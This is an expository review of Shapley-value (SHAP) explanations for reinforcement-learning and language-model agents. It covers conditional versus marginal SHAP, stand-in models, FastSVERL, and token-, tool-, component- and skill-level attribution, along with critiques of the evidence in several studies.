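$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. Many agents also learn to predict the return from each state. Researchers call this predictor a value function, but it is unrelated to the value function in SHAP, so "return predictor" is a clearer name.

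To apply SHAP to a policy, one can treat the features of a state as the players and the probability of one action as the payoff.

### From single states to a summary of the policy

*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviews more than 250 papers and sorts them by what they explain and by the form of the explanation. They may explain a whole policy, a sequence of steps or a single action, and the explanation may be, for example, a decision tree or a set of example sequences. The survey places SHAP among the summaries of policies. Six of the 29 works in that group use it. A larger group of 88 works makes the policy itself readable or fits a readable stand-in model to it.

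Researchers usually compute SHAP values for each state of one or more episodes and then plot them. In one of the six works, on controlling a machine, a curve for each feature shows its importance over an episode. This keeps the order of events, which an average would lose. A spacecraft's leg sensors, for example, may matter only in the last moments of a landing.

The six works differ in what they explain. In *Collective eXplainable AI* (2021), the players are whole agents in a team, and the payoff is the team's reward. The resulting values are the agents' average contributions to that reward, and the paper notes that they can't explain a single action or episode.

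Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026), in *ReShap*, averaged SHAP values instead of plotting them over time. They trained agents to play Ms. Pac-Man with three algorithms, ran 1,000 episodes with each, and charted the mean absolute SHAP value of every feature. The features were 16 numbers that a neural network extracted from the screen. A long bar shows that the agent relies on that number, but not whether the number represents a ghost, a wall or a pellet.

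One of the three agents took the same action in every state it visited, and its SHAP values were negligible. These values are correct because the agent's output never differed from its average, but the agent might still act differently in a state it did not visit.

Some studies use the action as the payoff, which works for a steering angle but not for separate moves. If a game's moves are numbered 0 to 8, the average of moves 0 and 8 is move 4, which may have nothing to do with either. Beechey and colleagues object to earlier uses of SHAP for this reason and recommend explaining action probabilities instead. Qian and colleagues showed how little the numbering means by fitting a linear regression to the action numbers in RoadRunner, a game with 18 actions. When the regression played the game, it earned almost none of the original agents' return. Logistic regression, which treats the actions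 as separate categories, earned 90.5% of one agent's return and 107% of another's.

### Explaining a stand-in for the agent

*IxDRL* (Sequeira and Gervasio, 2023) applied SHAP to an agent that commands an army in the game StarCraft II. The agent's main goal was to destroy an enemy command centre. In 1,000 runs, it succeeded in 36%, lost all its units in 25%, and reached the time limit in the rest.

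The agent observed the battle as three map layers of 192 by 144 cells, or 82,944 numbers, which is too many for a readable chart. The researchers therefore described each moment with features such as the types of units and the sizes of the two forces. They calculated several measures of the agent's competence at each moment. One measure, "value", was the output of the agent's return predictor on a scale from −1 to 1. Another, "confidence", was higher when the policy strongly favoured a few actions. The researchers then trained boosted trees to predict each measure from the features, and computed SHAP values for the trees.

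These SHAP values explain the policy only indirectly. They explain trees that predict a measure of the agent, and they divide credit among descriptions that the agent never received as inputs. Some of these descriptions record the orders that the agent gave its units, so a chart could attribute the agent's confidence to an order that resulted from the same decision.

The method is still useful for its intended purpose, which is finding the situations in which an agent predicts high or low returns. The StarCraft agent predicted high returns only when it had Banshees, aircraft that can fly over obstacles and that the enemy can't shoot down. A developer could use this result to decide which battles the agent should practise, but it doesn't show what the agent does with the aircraft.

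Using a stand-in for the policy itself raises another problem, because small disagreements add up over an episode. Qian and colleagues fitted a decision tree and a logistic regression to one agent in a lunar-landing task. The tree chose the agent's action in 78% of states and the regression in 73%, but when each controlled the lander, the tree got 45.6% of the agent's return and the regression got 198.4%. One action that differs from the agent's puts the lander in a new position, where the stand-in may differ again. Accuracy on single states is therefore weak evidence that a stand-in behaves like the agent, even when the stand-in gets a higher return.

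*XRL-Bench* (2024) is more favourable to indirect explanations. It compared seven methods on agents whose states are tables of numbers. TabularSHAP, which explains an agent indirectly, had superior fidelity and good stability. DeepSHAP, a version of SHAP for neural networks, gave the most stable explanations. A stable explanation is easier to rely on, but it can still be consistently misleading.

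### Behaviour, outcomes and predictions

Beechey and colleagues distinguish three things to explain about an agent. Behaviour is the probability that the agent takes an action. An outcome is what follows from the agent's actions, and Beechey and colleagues focus on the expected return. A prediction is an estimate of that return, made by the agent or by an observer. Each has its own payoff, so each has its own Shapley values.

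The main example is a vehicle that passes two junctions on its way to a destination. The sign at the first junction shows a right arrow and a distance of 10 miles. The sign at the second shows a left arrow and a distance of 2 miles. The vehicle turns right and then left.

Suppose that it reads only the arrow, and guesses if it can't see one. At the first junction, it turns right with probability 1 if it sees the arrow and 0.5 if it doesn't, whether or not it sees the distance. The direction should therefore get a Shapley value of 0.5, and the distance should get 0. SHAP can't observe how the vehicle would act with part of a sign missing, so it has to fill in the missing part, and the marginal and conditional versions do this differently:

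| Known part of the first sign | Actual chance of turning right | Conditional SHAP | Marginal SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Direction only | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Distance only | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Both | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Value of direction** | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| **Value of distance** | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |

Conditional SHAP goes wrong when only the distance is known. A distance of 10 miles appears only at the first junction, where the vehicle always turns right, so the distance identifies the action just as the arrow does. It therefore gives the arrow and the distance 0.25 each, although the vehicle never uses the distance.

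Marginal SHAP combines the 10 miles with an arrow from either sign. Half the time, this produces a sign with a left arrow and 10 miles, where the vehicle would turn left. This gives the correct values of 0.5 and 0, but only by using signs that never occur on the route.

Beechey and colleagues defend their use of the conditional version by arguing that neural networks tend to use every feature at least a little, and that a policy's response to an impossible state has no clear meaning. The second argument is weak for this vehicle, because its rule covers any arrow, but it is stronger for a network that has seen only the two real signs.

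However, the conditional values would be the same for a vehicle that ignored the arrows and turned right at 10 miles and left at 2. If a sign later showed a left arrow and 10 miles, the arrow-reading vehicle would turn left and the other would turn right. Someone who had only the conditional values could not predict which way the vehicle would turn.

The same journey also shows how the three targets differ. Each turn costs 1 point, and reaching the destination earns 10, so the return is 8 from the first junction and 9 from the second. The conditional values are:

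| Junction | Behaviour (the turn taken) | Outcome (return) | Prediction (estimated return) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.25 each | 0 each | −0.25 each |
| Second | 0.25 each | 2.5 each | 0.25 each |

At the first junction, both turns lead to the destination by routes of equal length. The sign determines which way the vehicle goes but doesn't affect the return, so the outcome values are 0. At the second junction, a wrong turn takes the vehicle off the map, for a return of −1. The average return would be 4 if the vehicle guessed and is 9 when it reads the sign, so the outcome values for the two parts of the sign add up to 5.

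The prediction values show how each sign changes an observer's estimate of the return, and they are unrelated to steering. Without seeing a sign, the observer would expect a return of 8.5, the average of 8 and 9. The first sign shows that the vehicle is still far away, which lowers the estimate to 8, and the second raises it to 9.

The calculation of outcome values hides features only in the state being explained and assumes the agent can observe everything in all other states. This isolates the effect of one decision, but it can understate how much an agent needs information it uses constantly. For example, a program flying a plane would do almost as well if it lost access to its fuel gauge for one second, so the gauge would get a small value in every state, even though hiding it for the whole flight could be disastrous.

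### Why explaining the predicted return does not explain behaviour

Several earlier studies ran SHAP on an agent's return predictor. Beechey and colleagues use tic-tac-toe to show why the results don't explain how the agent acts. Their agent plays perfectly against a perfect opponent, so every game is a draw and the expected return is 0 from every position.

In one position, the opponent has two marks in the middle column, and the agent will lose unless it takes the bottom square. The prediction values of all nine squares are 0 because the return is always the same, so no square helps to predict it. Yet the opponent's two marks are the reason the agent has to block, and the outcome values are highest for those two squares. If those squares were hidden from the agent, it might move elsewhere and lose.

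A reader who used the prediction values to explain the agent's behaviour would wrongly conclude that the agent ignores the board. A reader could also wrongly conclude that an agent uses a feature it ignores. The distance on the road signs has prediction values of −0.25 and 0.25, although the vehicle that reads only arrows never uses the distance.

A feature's SHAP values can even have opposite signs, depending on what they explain. In a small version of the code-breaking game Mastermind, the agent has three guesses to find a two-letter code made of As and Bs. It guesses AA and learns that one letter is in the right place, so the code must be AB or BA. It then guesses BA. The clue has a positive value for this guess and for the outcome, because it rules out some of the codes. But it has a negative value for the predicted return, because a clue of zero would have left only one possible code,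 BB. Readers can't interpret a chart of these values unless they know whether it explains the agent's action, the outcome or the predicted return.

### Why signed contributions average to zero

To describe a policy as a whole, one might average each feature's contribution to an action over all the states that the agent visits. Beechey and colleagues prove that for conditional SHAP the answer is always zero. If $\phi_i(s,a)$ is the contribution of feature $i$ to the probability of action $a$ in state $s$, then for any policy

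$$\mathbb{E}_{s}\bigl[\phi_i(s,a)\bigr] = 0,$$

where the average gives each state a weight equal to how often the agent visits it.

With the road signs, for example, the direction contributes 0.25 to the probability of turning right at the first junction and −0.25 at the second. In general, the payoff of a group of features is the average probability of the action across all visited states that have the same values for those features as the state being explained. The average of this payoff over all visited states is the overall frequency of the action for every group, so adding a feature to a group doesn't change the payoff on average.

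Marginal SHAP values also average to zero over the explained states if those states are used as the background data. Marginal SHAP builds each mixed state from two visited ones, taking the known features from one and the unknown features from the other. Swapping the two states turns the mixture for a group of features into the mixture for its complement, so a group and its complement have the same average payoff over all pairs of states. Shapley values depend only on the differences between a group's payoff and its complement's, so they average to zero.

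A signed average of SHAP values over all the agent's actions is therefore useless as a summary of its behaviour, and the same is true for predictions. A feature that controls every action can have the same average as one the policy never uses.

Averaging the absolute values avoids the cancellation but hides which actions a feature favours. Another option is to average over only part of the agent's experience. For example, the direction's average contribution to turning right is 0.25 across the states where the vehicle turned right. Beechey and colleagues also suggest averaging over the actions in one state, weighted by their probabilities, but they consider the result's meaning unclear.

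Outcome values don't have to cancel, because their base value is the return the agent would get from one particular state if it saw none of that state's features, not an average over the visited states. In the road-sign example, the two parts of the sign have average outcome values of 1.25 each. Their sum, 2.5, is the average return the vehicle would lose by ignoring the sign at one junction.

Any average over states also gives long episodes more weight than short ones. Sequeira and Gervasio sorted 1,000 episodes of an agent playing the game Breakout into five groups. One high-scoring group had only 226 episodes, but they averaged about 2,900 steps and made up 73% of all steps. The largest group had 451 episodes, in which the agent made little progress, and made up only 13% of the steps. A mean absolute SHAP value over all states would mostly describe the long episodes, so a developer who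 wants to know why the agent so often fails early would need a separate chart for the short ones.

### Estimating Shapley values for agents

Exact values take even more computation for agents than for ordinary models. Each payoff is an average over the states that the agent visits, and outcome values also require an estimate of how well the agent would do if it acted on partial information.

*Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (Beechey and Şimşek, 2025) introduces FastSVERL, a method that trains neural networks to estimate Shapley values. To explain an agent's behaviour, one network learns to predict the average action probabilities for a state with some features hidden. A second network uses these probabilities as payoffs to learn the Shapley values. After training, the second network can estimate the values for any state in a single step, without sampling subsets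 of features again.

The method was tested on a version of Mastermind with 8 features and 53 states, which is small enough for exact calculation. The mean squared error fell below 0.01 for both the payoffs and the outcome values, which corresponds to a typical error below 0.1 in a game where a wrong guess loses 1 point. That is accurate enough to identify large contributions but not to rank small ones.

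They then tried versions with 24, 30 and 36 features. The largest had at least 280 billion states. Training remained manageable. The payoff network needed between 1.1 and 1.3 million updates, and the Shapley network needed between 710,000 and 780,000. Neither number increased steadily as the game grew. The Shapley network's final loss was between 0.001 and 0.002.

That loss is much weaker evidence than the error in the small game. It measures how well the Shapley network fits the payoff network's estimates, so it would be low even if those estimates were wrong. Beechey and Şimşek acknowledge this. Nobody can calculate the exact values at that size for comparison.

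A variant of the method removes the payoff network and therefore its errors. Each training step instead picks one visited state that matches the known features and uses the agent's action probability there as the payoff. A single state gives a noisy payoff, but the noise averages out during training. In the small Mastermind game, the variant halved the total training time and was as accurate as using exact payoffs. The variant will be harder to apply to a robot with continuous sensor readings, because two states almost never match exactly.

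Explanations can also go out of date while an agent is still learning. Beechey and Şimşek trained the explanation networks alongside an agent. With only one or two network updates per policy update, the error rose sharply when the agent suddenly improved, but with 10 or 50 it stayed relatively low. A chart from an earlier stage of training may therefore describe a policy the agent no longer follows.

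### What the values leave out about the agent's reasoning

Beechey and colleagues warn that Shapley values do not reveal "causal mechanisms or the internal reasoning behind the agent's choices". As an example of how easily people supply their own explanations, they cite their earlier paper about an agent that drives a taxi. They had accidentally swapped the contributions of the taxi's two map coordinates and then interpreted the swapped values, focusing on a few of the feature combinations that a Shapley value averages and overlooking the rest.

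The researchers recommend treating an interpretation as a hypothesis to check. In a game of Minesweeper on a 4-by-4 grid, some unopened squares that hid mines had negative outcome values. One possible reason was that seeing an unopened square made the agent more likely to open it. The outcome values could not confirm this, so the researchers calculated each square's contribution to the probability that the agent would open it. The contributions were positive, which supported the hypothesis.

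This check compares one set of Shapley values with another, so it can't show how the agent computes its moves. If a tic-tac-toe program that searches ahead always makes the same moves as one that looks them up in a table, the two programs have the same Shapley values for behaviour and outcome, as with the different programs for the risk score.

### Whether explanations help people predict an agent

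*Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proposes testing explanations by asking people to predict an agent's next action or its goal. Asking for the next action doesn't work if the explanation reveals it. A SHAP chart headed "contributions to turning right" nearly does, so a fair test of SHAP would have to ask about states that the charts don't cover.

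Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) ran the second kind of test in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*. They trained four Ms. Pac-Man agents with different goals: eating dots, eating energy pills and ghosts, surviving, and losing a life as quickly as possible. They showed 100 people explanations of the agents' decisions and asked which goal each agent was pursuing. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

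| Explanation | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Video of the agent in a similar situation during training | 53.0% |
| Description and chart of the rewards it expected over the next 40 steps | 34.9% |
| Description of its next action | 28.7% |
| Map of the parts of the screen that most influenced its next action | 22.5% |

The map came from SARFA, not SHAP, but it shows much the same thing as SHAP values for behaviour. With about 400 answers, 22.5% is too close to 25% to show that the map was worse than guessing. But it clearly didn't help, and the most common answer was wrong for all four goals. A likely reason is that the same feature can matter for opposite purposes. An agent that flees from ghosts, one that hunts them and one that tries to get caught would all respond strongly to a nearby ghost.

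SHAP values have signs, so they could at least show whether the ghost made a move towards it more or less likely. It is unclear whether people would use that information well. Towers and colleagues found that participants were generally overconfident, and that their ratings of how well they understood an explanation did not correlate with their accuracy.

Qian and colleagues' study of 50 people came closer to testing whether people can predict an agent's actions, but it used a decision tree instead of SHAP values. Participants saw a state from Ms. Pac-Man and the tree, and worked out which action the tree gave for that state. The researchers marked the answers against the tree, not the original agent, so the task measured whether people could follow the tree's branches. Sequeira and Gervasio did not test their SHAP charts on users, and Beechey and Şimşek write that user studies are still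 essential for finding out whether the values they compute help people understand an agent.

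## Applying SHAP to language-model agents

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model works on a task over many steps. To change a flight, for example, it might look up the booking, read the fare rules, search for seats and then rebook. At each step the model writes text, which can include a call to a tool such as the airline's booking system. The program runs the tool and adds the result to the text the model reads at the next step. That text, together with any notes the agent saves, is the agent's state.

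A credit model has a fixed list of features, but an agent's players could be the words of the request, its tools, the entries in its memory or the steps it takes. Removing any of these can change everything that comes after. If the airline agent can't look up the booking, it may ask the customer for the details or guess them, and every later step then starts from a different state. SHAP credits the lookup tool with all of these later differences. Holding the later steps fixed instead brings back the problem of impossible inputs, now across a whole trajectory, because the agent would be changing a booking whose number it had never seen.

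An agent's output is text, so the analyst has to convert it to a number before computing Shapley values. Some methods measure how much the agent's response changes, which explains its behaviour, while others explain the outcome by measuring whether the agent completes the task.

### Words as players

*TokenSHAP* (Horovicz and Goldshmidt, 2024) treats the tokens of a prompt (words or pieces of words) as the players. The method deletes some of the tokens and sends the rest to the model. The payoff is the similarity between the new response and the response to the full prompt, measured by the words they share. The method always tries deleting each token by itself, and it can add a random sample of other subsets. A token's score is the average similarity when it is present minus the average when it is absent.

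This difference is not the Shapley value, because it does not weight the subsets by size. If the response stays the same when three particular words are all present and otherwise has a similarity of 0, the Shapley value of each word is 1/3. But over all eight subsets of these words, the average similarity is 1/4 with a given word and 0 without it, so each word scores 1/4. TokenSHAP rescales its scores afterwards, but rescaling does not generally recover the Shapley proportions. *TabSHAP* (2026), which applies the same kind of score to tables written out as text, acknowledges that it only approximates Shapley values.

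Horovicz and Goldshmidt tested their method, TokenSHAP, by inserting random words into prompts. It scored the original words 0.033 higher on average than the inserted ones. The gap was 0.019 when a language model rated the words and 0.017 when the scores were random. Random scores should show no gap on average, so chance or some feature of the test may account for about half of TokenSHAP's gap.

Language models also choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different responses. Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik (2025) show in *llmSHAP* that this can break the efficiency condition. In the sum of all the features' Shapley values, the payoff of each intermediate subset appears with both plus and minus signs and cancels out. If the model runs again each time a payoff is needed, the payoffs for the same subset may differ and not cancel.

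Storing the model's response to each subset of features and reusing it gives each subset a single value, as SHAP requires. It also reduces the number of model calls for ten features from 10,240 to 1,024. But Naudot and colleagues warn that it can make the model look more predictable than it is. Averaging several responses to each subset shows typical behaviour better, but takes several times as many calls.

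Testing every subset of just ten players takes 1,024 model calls, and an agent's prompt can contain thousands of tokens. *TokenShapley* (2025) avoids sampling by calculating exact values on a nearest-neighbour model that it uses for attribution. *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* (2026) trains a network to estimate the values for models that process images and text. For comparison, it runs Kernel SHAP with 1,500 subsets per example, although the examples average only 25 players. Both methods save model calls by adding another model, whose errors can enter the explanation.

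### Tools as players

An agent has far fewer tools than a prompt has words. *AgentSHAP* (Horovicz, 2025) runs an agent with different subsets of its tools and scores each response by its similarity to the original response. It measures similarity with embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, so a paraphrase can count as similar even if it shares few words with the original.

With eight tools, the method tests about half of the 256 subsets, which takes roughly 130 runs for one request. The number of runs still doubles with each new tool, so at the same sampling rate, an agent with 20 tools would need more than 500,000.

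Horovicz tested the method on GPT-4o-mini, with requests for arithmetic, share prices and encyclopedia facts. When the agent also had four irrelevant tools, such as one for playing music, the expected tool scored 0.53 on average and the irrelevant ones 0.07. The expected tool scored highest for six of seven requests. In another test, removing the highest-scoring tool lowered the similarity to the original response by 0.67, while removing the lowest-scoring one lowered it by 0.05.

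The second result is weaker than it looks because the test mostly repeats part of the score calculation, which already removes each tool by itself. The requests were also easy to match to tools, so a log of the agent's tool calls might have identified the right tool without any extra runs. Horovicz points out that a tool can appear in the log and contribute little, which is a good reason to want more than a log, but these requests hardly test for this case.

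A tool's score measures how much the tool changes the response, not whether it makes the response better. If a search tool returns a false claim and the agent repeats it, removing the tool changes the response, so the tool gets a high score. AgentSHAP covers single requests and does not record the order of the agent's tool calls. In the flight example, it could show that the booking tool mattered but not that the agent used it before checking the fare rules.

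### Components, instructions and memories as players

Using task success as the payoff separates helpful parts from harmful ones. *Who's the MVP?* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divides an agent into four modules, for planning, reasoning, action and reflection. A small model, Llama 3 8B, runs all four by default. For each of the 16 combinations of modules, the researchers replace Llama with the model they want to test and measure the success rate. Every combination works because no module is ever removed, but the Shapley values measure only how much better or worse the new model is than Llama at each job.

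Liu (2026), in *More Is Not Always Better*, switched five components of an agent on and off in all 32 combinations, which gives exact Shapley values. The agent used Llama 3.1 8B to answer questions that require combining several facts, and its score could range from 0 to 1. Tool use had a Shapley value of 0.177, structured reasoning 0.028, reflection 0.004, memory −0.016 and planning −0.029. In ten repeated runs, the agent with only tool use averaged 0.233, compared with 0.177 for the agent with all five components.

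Reflection's Shapley value of 0.004 is an average, and its effect on a particular agent can be larger. Adding reflection to the agent with only tool use lowered its score from 0.284 to 0.212. With the 70B version of Llama, the same change raised the score from 0.369 to 0.441. The Shapley values therefore apply only to one model on one type of task. A developer who has already run all 32 combinations would do better to compare those scores directly than to choose components by their average effects.

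*Interpreting Agentic Systems* (2026) objects to the whole approach because an agent's parts often depend on one another, so most subsets are undefined or certain to fail. If an agent needs both a lookup tool and a booking tool to succeed, each gets half the credit, even if the agent always uses one well and often misuses the other. The objection is right about tightly linked parts but too broad. Liu's agent could run with any subset of its components, and Yang and colleagues avoided the problem by replacing modules instead of removing them.

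The same difficulty arises with skills, which are files of written instructions that an agent loads for a type of task. In *SkillShapley*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) treated the steps of three skills as players. The skills had 9, 10 and 11 steps, and testing every subset on three tasks took 10,752 runs. In a scheduling skill, code showing when to consider a different machine had a value of 0.116. In a skill for writing offer letters, a sentence explaining a quirk of Word files had a value of −0.019.

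Removing the steps with the highest Shapley values lowered success faster than removing the steps ranked highest by simpler methods. But this test used the same runs as the Shapley calculation, so it doesn't show how well the ranking would work on new tasks. Liu and colleagues also caution that removing one step can make an entire workflow collapse, so a step may have a high value only because later steps depend on it.

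Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *What Is a Skill Worth?*, test only subsets that form a usable document. If a rule refers to a script, the script must be added before the rule. As with asymmetric Shapley values, this gives up the equal weighting of all orders in which parts can be added. They also remove text in two ways, by deleting it and by replacing it with neutral text of the same length. The difference between the two results estimates how much an instruction harms the agent just by taking up space.

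With 50 instructions, 40 tasks and only 10 joining orders, the full calculation would take 40,800 agent runs. Li and colleagues test each order on a small sample of tasks and stop once the score is close to that of the full skill. By their formula, testing each order on eight tasks would reduce the total to about 1,900 runs.

An agent's memories can also be the players. *Dual-Grained Agent Memory and Shapley Context Attribution for Multimodal Agentic Learner* (2026) runs a model with different subsets of the rules in its memory and uses the resulting values to decide which rules to retrieve later. *Top-k Retrieval Leaves Memory Value Undetermined* (2026) describes a related method, MemLens, for deciding which memories to keep. In *Interpreting Emergent Extreme Events in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), the players are the actions of each agent at each time step. Four agents over five steps make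 20 players, and 1,000 samples were usually enough to match the exact values closely. This is the only one of these methods that assigns credit to a particular moment in a run.

### Explaining a predictor of success

SHAP takes less computation when it is applied to a small model instead of the agent itself. Researchers record many runs of the agent, describe each run with a few features, and train the small model to predict success from those features. *From Features to Actions* (Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues, 2026) compared this approach with reading the records of the runs.

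The researchers began with an ordinary task, classifying job advertisements as IT or non-IT. To measure stability, they changed the inputs slightly and checked how similar SHAP's feature rankings remained. The average rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings, was 0.86 for a logistic regression and 0.61 for a neural network. SHAP's rankings were therefore fairly consistent for the logistic regression, the simpler classifier. The researchers did not measure stability for the agents, so these results don't show whether SHAP's rankings are less consistent for agents.

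The main agent test used 50 airline customer-service tasks from a benchmark called TAU-bench, with OpenAI's o4-mini as the agent's model. GPT-5 then read the record of each run, without being told whether the run had succeeded, and labelled it for six kinds of violation. A state-tracking violation, for example, means that the agent lost track of the facts of the case. The researchers trained a logistic regression to predict success from the six labels and computed its SHAP values:

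| Label | Mean absolute SHAP value | Violated in failed runs | Violated in successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent alignment | 0.473 | 63% | 42% |
| State tracking | 0.422 | 53% | 19% |
| Tool correctness | 0.415 | 32% | 45% |
| Tool choice | 0.122 | 26% | 29% |
| Error awareness and recovery | 0.115 | 68% | 68% |
| Plan adherence | 0.090 | 21% | 13% |

These SHAP values explain the regression, a stand-in model. Its only inputs are six yes/no labels produced by another language model, so it never receives the customer's request, the tools or anything the agent wrote. A different set of labels would give different SHAP values even if the agent stayed the same. Chaduvula and colleagues also don't report how accurately the regression predicts success, so it is unclear how much of the difference between successful and failed runs the values describe.

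The stand-in can't locate the fault in a particular run either. Because the stand-in is linear, a state-tracking violation gets the same SHAP value in every run that has one, whether the agent lost track of the state at its third step or its thirtieth. A developer could take the value as a sign that lost state was a likely problem, but would still have to find where it happened.

### What the execution records showed

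State tracking shows the clearest difference between failed and successful runs, but SHAP ranks it second, probably because intent violations were more common. Intent violations occurred in 25 of the 50 runs and state-tracking violations in 16. For a given coefficient, a yes/no feature has a larger mean absolute SHAP value when it is closer to an even split. If the SHAP values cover all 50 runs, they imply that the regression gives a state-tracking violation slightly more weight than an intent violation, with coefficients of about 0.97 and 0.95.

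The score for tool correctness is more misleading, because it is almost as high as the score for state tracking even though agents violated tool correctness more often in successful runs. Chaduvula and colleagues suggest that these violations may be minor mistakes that agents can recover from, perhaps made while attempting more complicated tool calls. A bar chart of mean absolute values would hide the direction of this association, but their beeswarm plot shows it, as does the comparison of percentages in the table.

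The records can also help a developer find where a run went wrong, by following the agent's actions, tool calls and results until, for example, it uses a date the customer has already changed. According to Chaduvula and colleagues, failures on the airline tasks tended to develop gradually, as the agent's information about the booking became less accurate. In AssistantBench, a set of web-browsing tasks they ran with GPT-4.1, a single wrong choice of tool could end the attempt.

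However, the two methods being compared are not independent, because the percentages and the SHAP values both come from GPT-5's labels. The study doesn't test whether those labels identified the true cause of each failure. The records have the advantage because someone can trace a label back to the step behind it. But they still describe the agent's actions rather than the language model's internal computation, and the agent's written reasoning may not be what led it to act.

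The samples are also very small. The airline percentages fit 19 failures and 31 successes, so the state-tracking figures are 10 of 19 and 6 of 31. Fisher's exact test puts the probability of so large a difference arising by chance at about 0.03, which is weak evidence when the study compares six labels. Elsewhere the paper lists 22 failures and 28 successes for the same 50 tasks and doesn't explain the mismatch.

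The web-browsing test used only 33 AssistantBench tasks, and the agent completed two. Tool-choice violations appeared in 48% of the failures and in neither success, but two successes are too few to support a comparison. The paper also gives the accuracy as 17.39%, but two out of 33 is 6%.

Even the airline result is only an association. Runs with a state-tracking violation succeeded 37.5% of the time and the others 73.5%, which the paper describes as a 49% reduction in the probability of success. Harder tasks could cause both the violations and the failures. A better test would restart failed runs from just before the violation, correct the agent's state and measure how many then succeed. The two agents' models also date from April 2025, so the rates may not hold for the much stronger models of late 2026.

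### SHAP as a summary of many runs

Reading the records is practical for 50 runs but not for thousands. In *Measuring Cross-Task Behavioral Consistency in Language Model Agents*, Banerjee and Raichura (2026) studied 9,191 runs by six agents attempting to fix software problems. They described each run with 12 features, such as the number of steps and the share of steps with errors. They trained boosted trees to predict success from these features, then grouped the runs by their SHAP values.

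One group had short runs with few errors, averaging 21 steps and succeeding 35% of the time. Another had long runs with many errors, averaging 104 steps and succeeding 7% of the time. Grouping the runs this way is useful for choosing which records to read.

The same study shows how much a stand-in can add to the differences between agents. Banerjee and Raichura measured each agent's consistency by how similar its SHAP values were from run to run, on a scale where 1 means the values are always in the same proportions. Three agents using models from Anthropic and OpenAI scored between 0.77 and 0.83, and three using Llama scored between 0.07 and 0.09. When the researchers compared the original features instead, all six scored between 0.28 and 0.54, and the two groups were no longer distinct.

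They take this as evidence that SHAP identifies the behaviour that matters for success. But the stand-in was only moderately accurate. Given one successful and one failed run, it would rank the successful one higher 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It may also have learned to recognise which agent produced a run, as Banerjee and Raichura acknowledge. The Llama agents all used the same surrounding software, which could also explain part of the gap.

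Readers can judge this kind of summary more easily when it comes with the stand-in's accuracy. *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova, 2026) reports this for a related problem. The study fitted a small network to predict how well reward models, which score responses during chatbot training, handled each pair of responses. The network explained between 33% and 63% of the variation, depending on the dataset and the measure, and its SHAP values can't account for the rest.

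Sometimes a small model is part of the agent. *TabAgent* (2026) replaces a language-model component that draws up shortlists with a small classifier and applies SHAP to the classifier. Features describing the state of the work, such as whether a software interface was missing, had the highest scores, above those for the task description. Here SHAP explains the model that makes the shortlist rather than a stand-in for it, but it doesn't explain the language model that makes the agent's other decisions.
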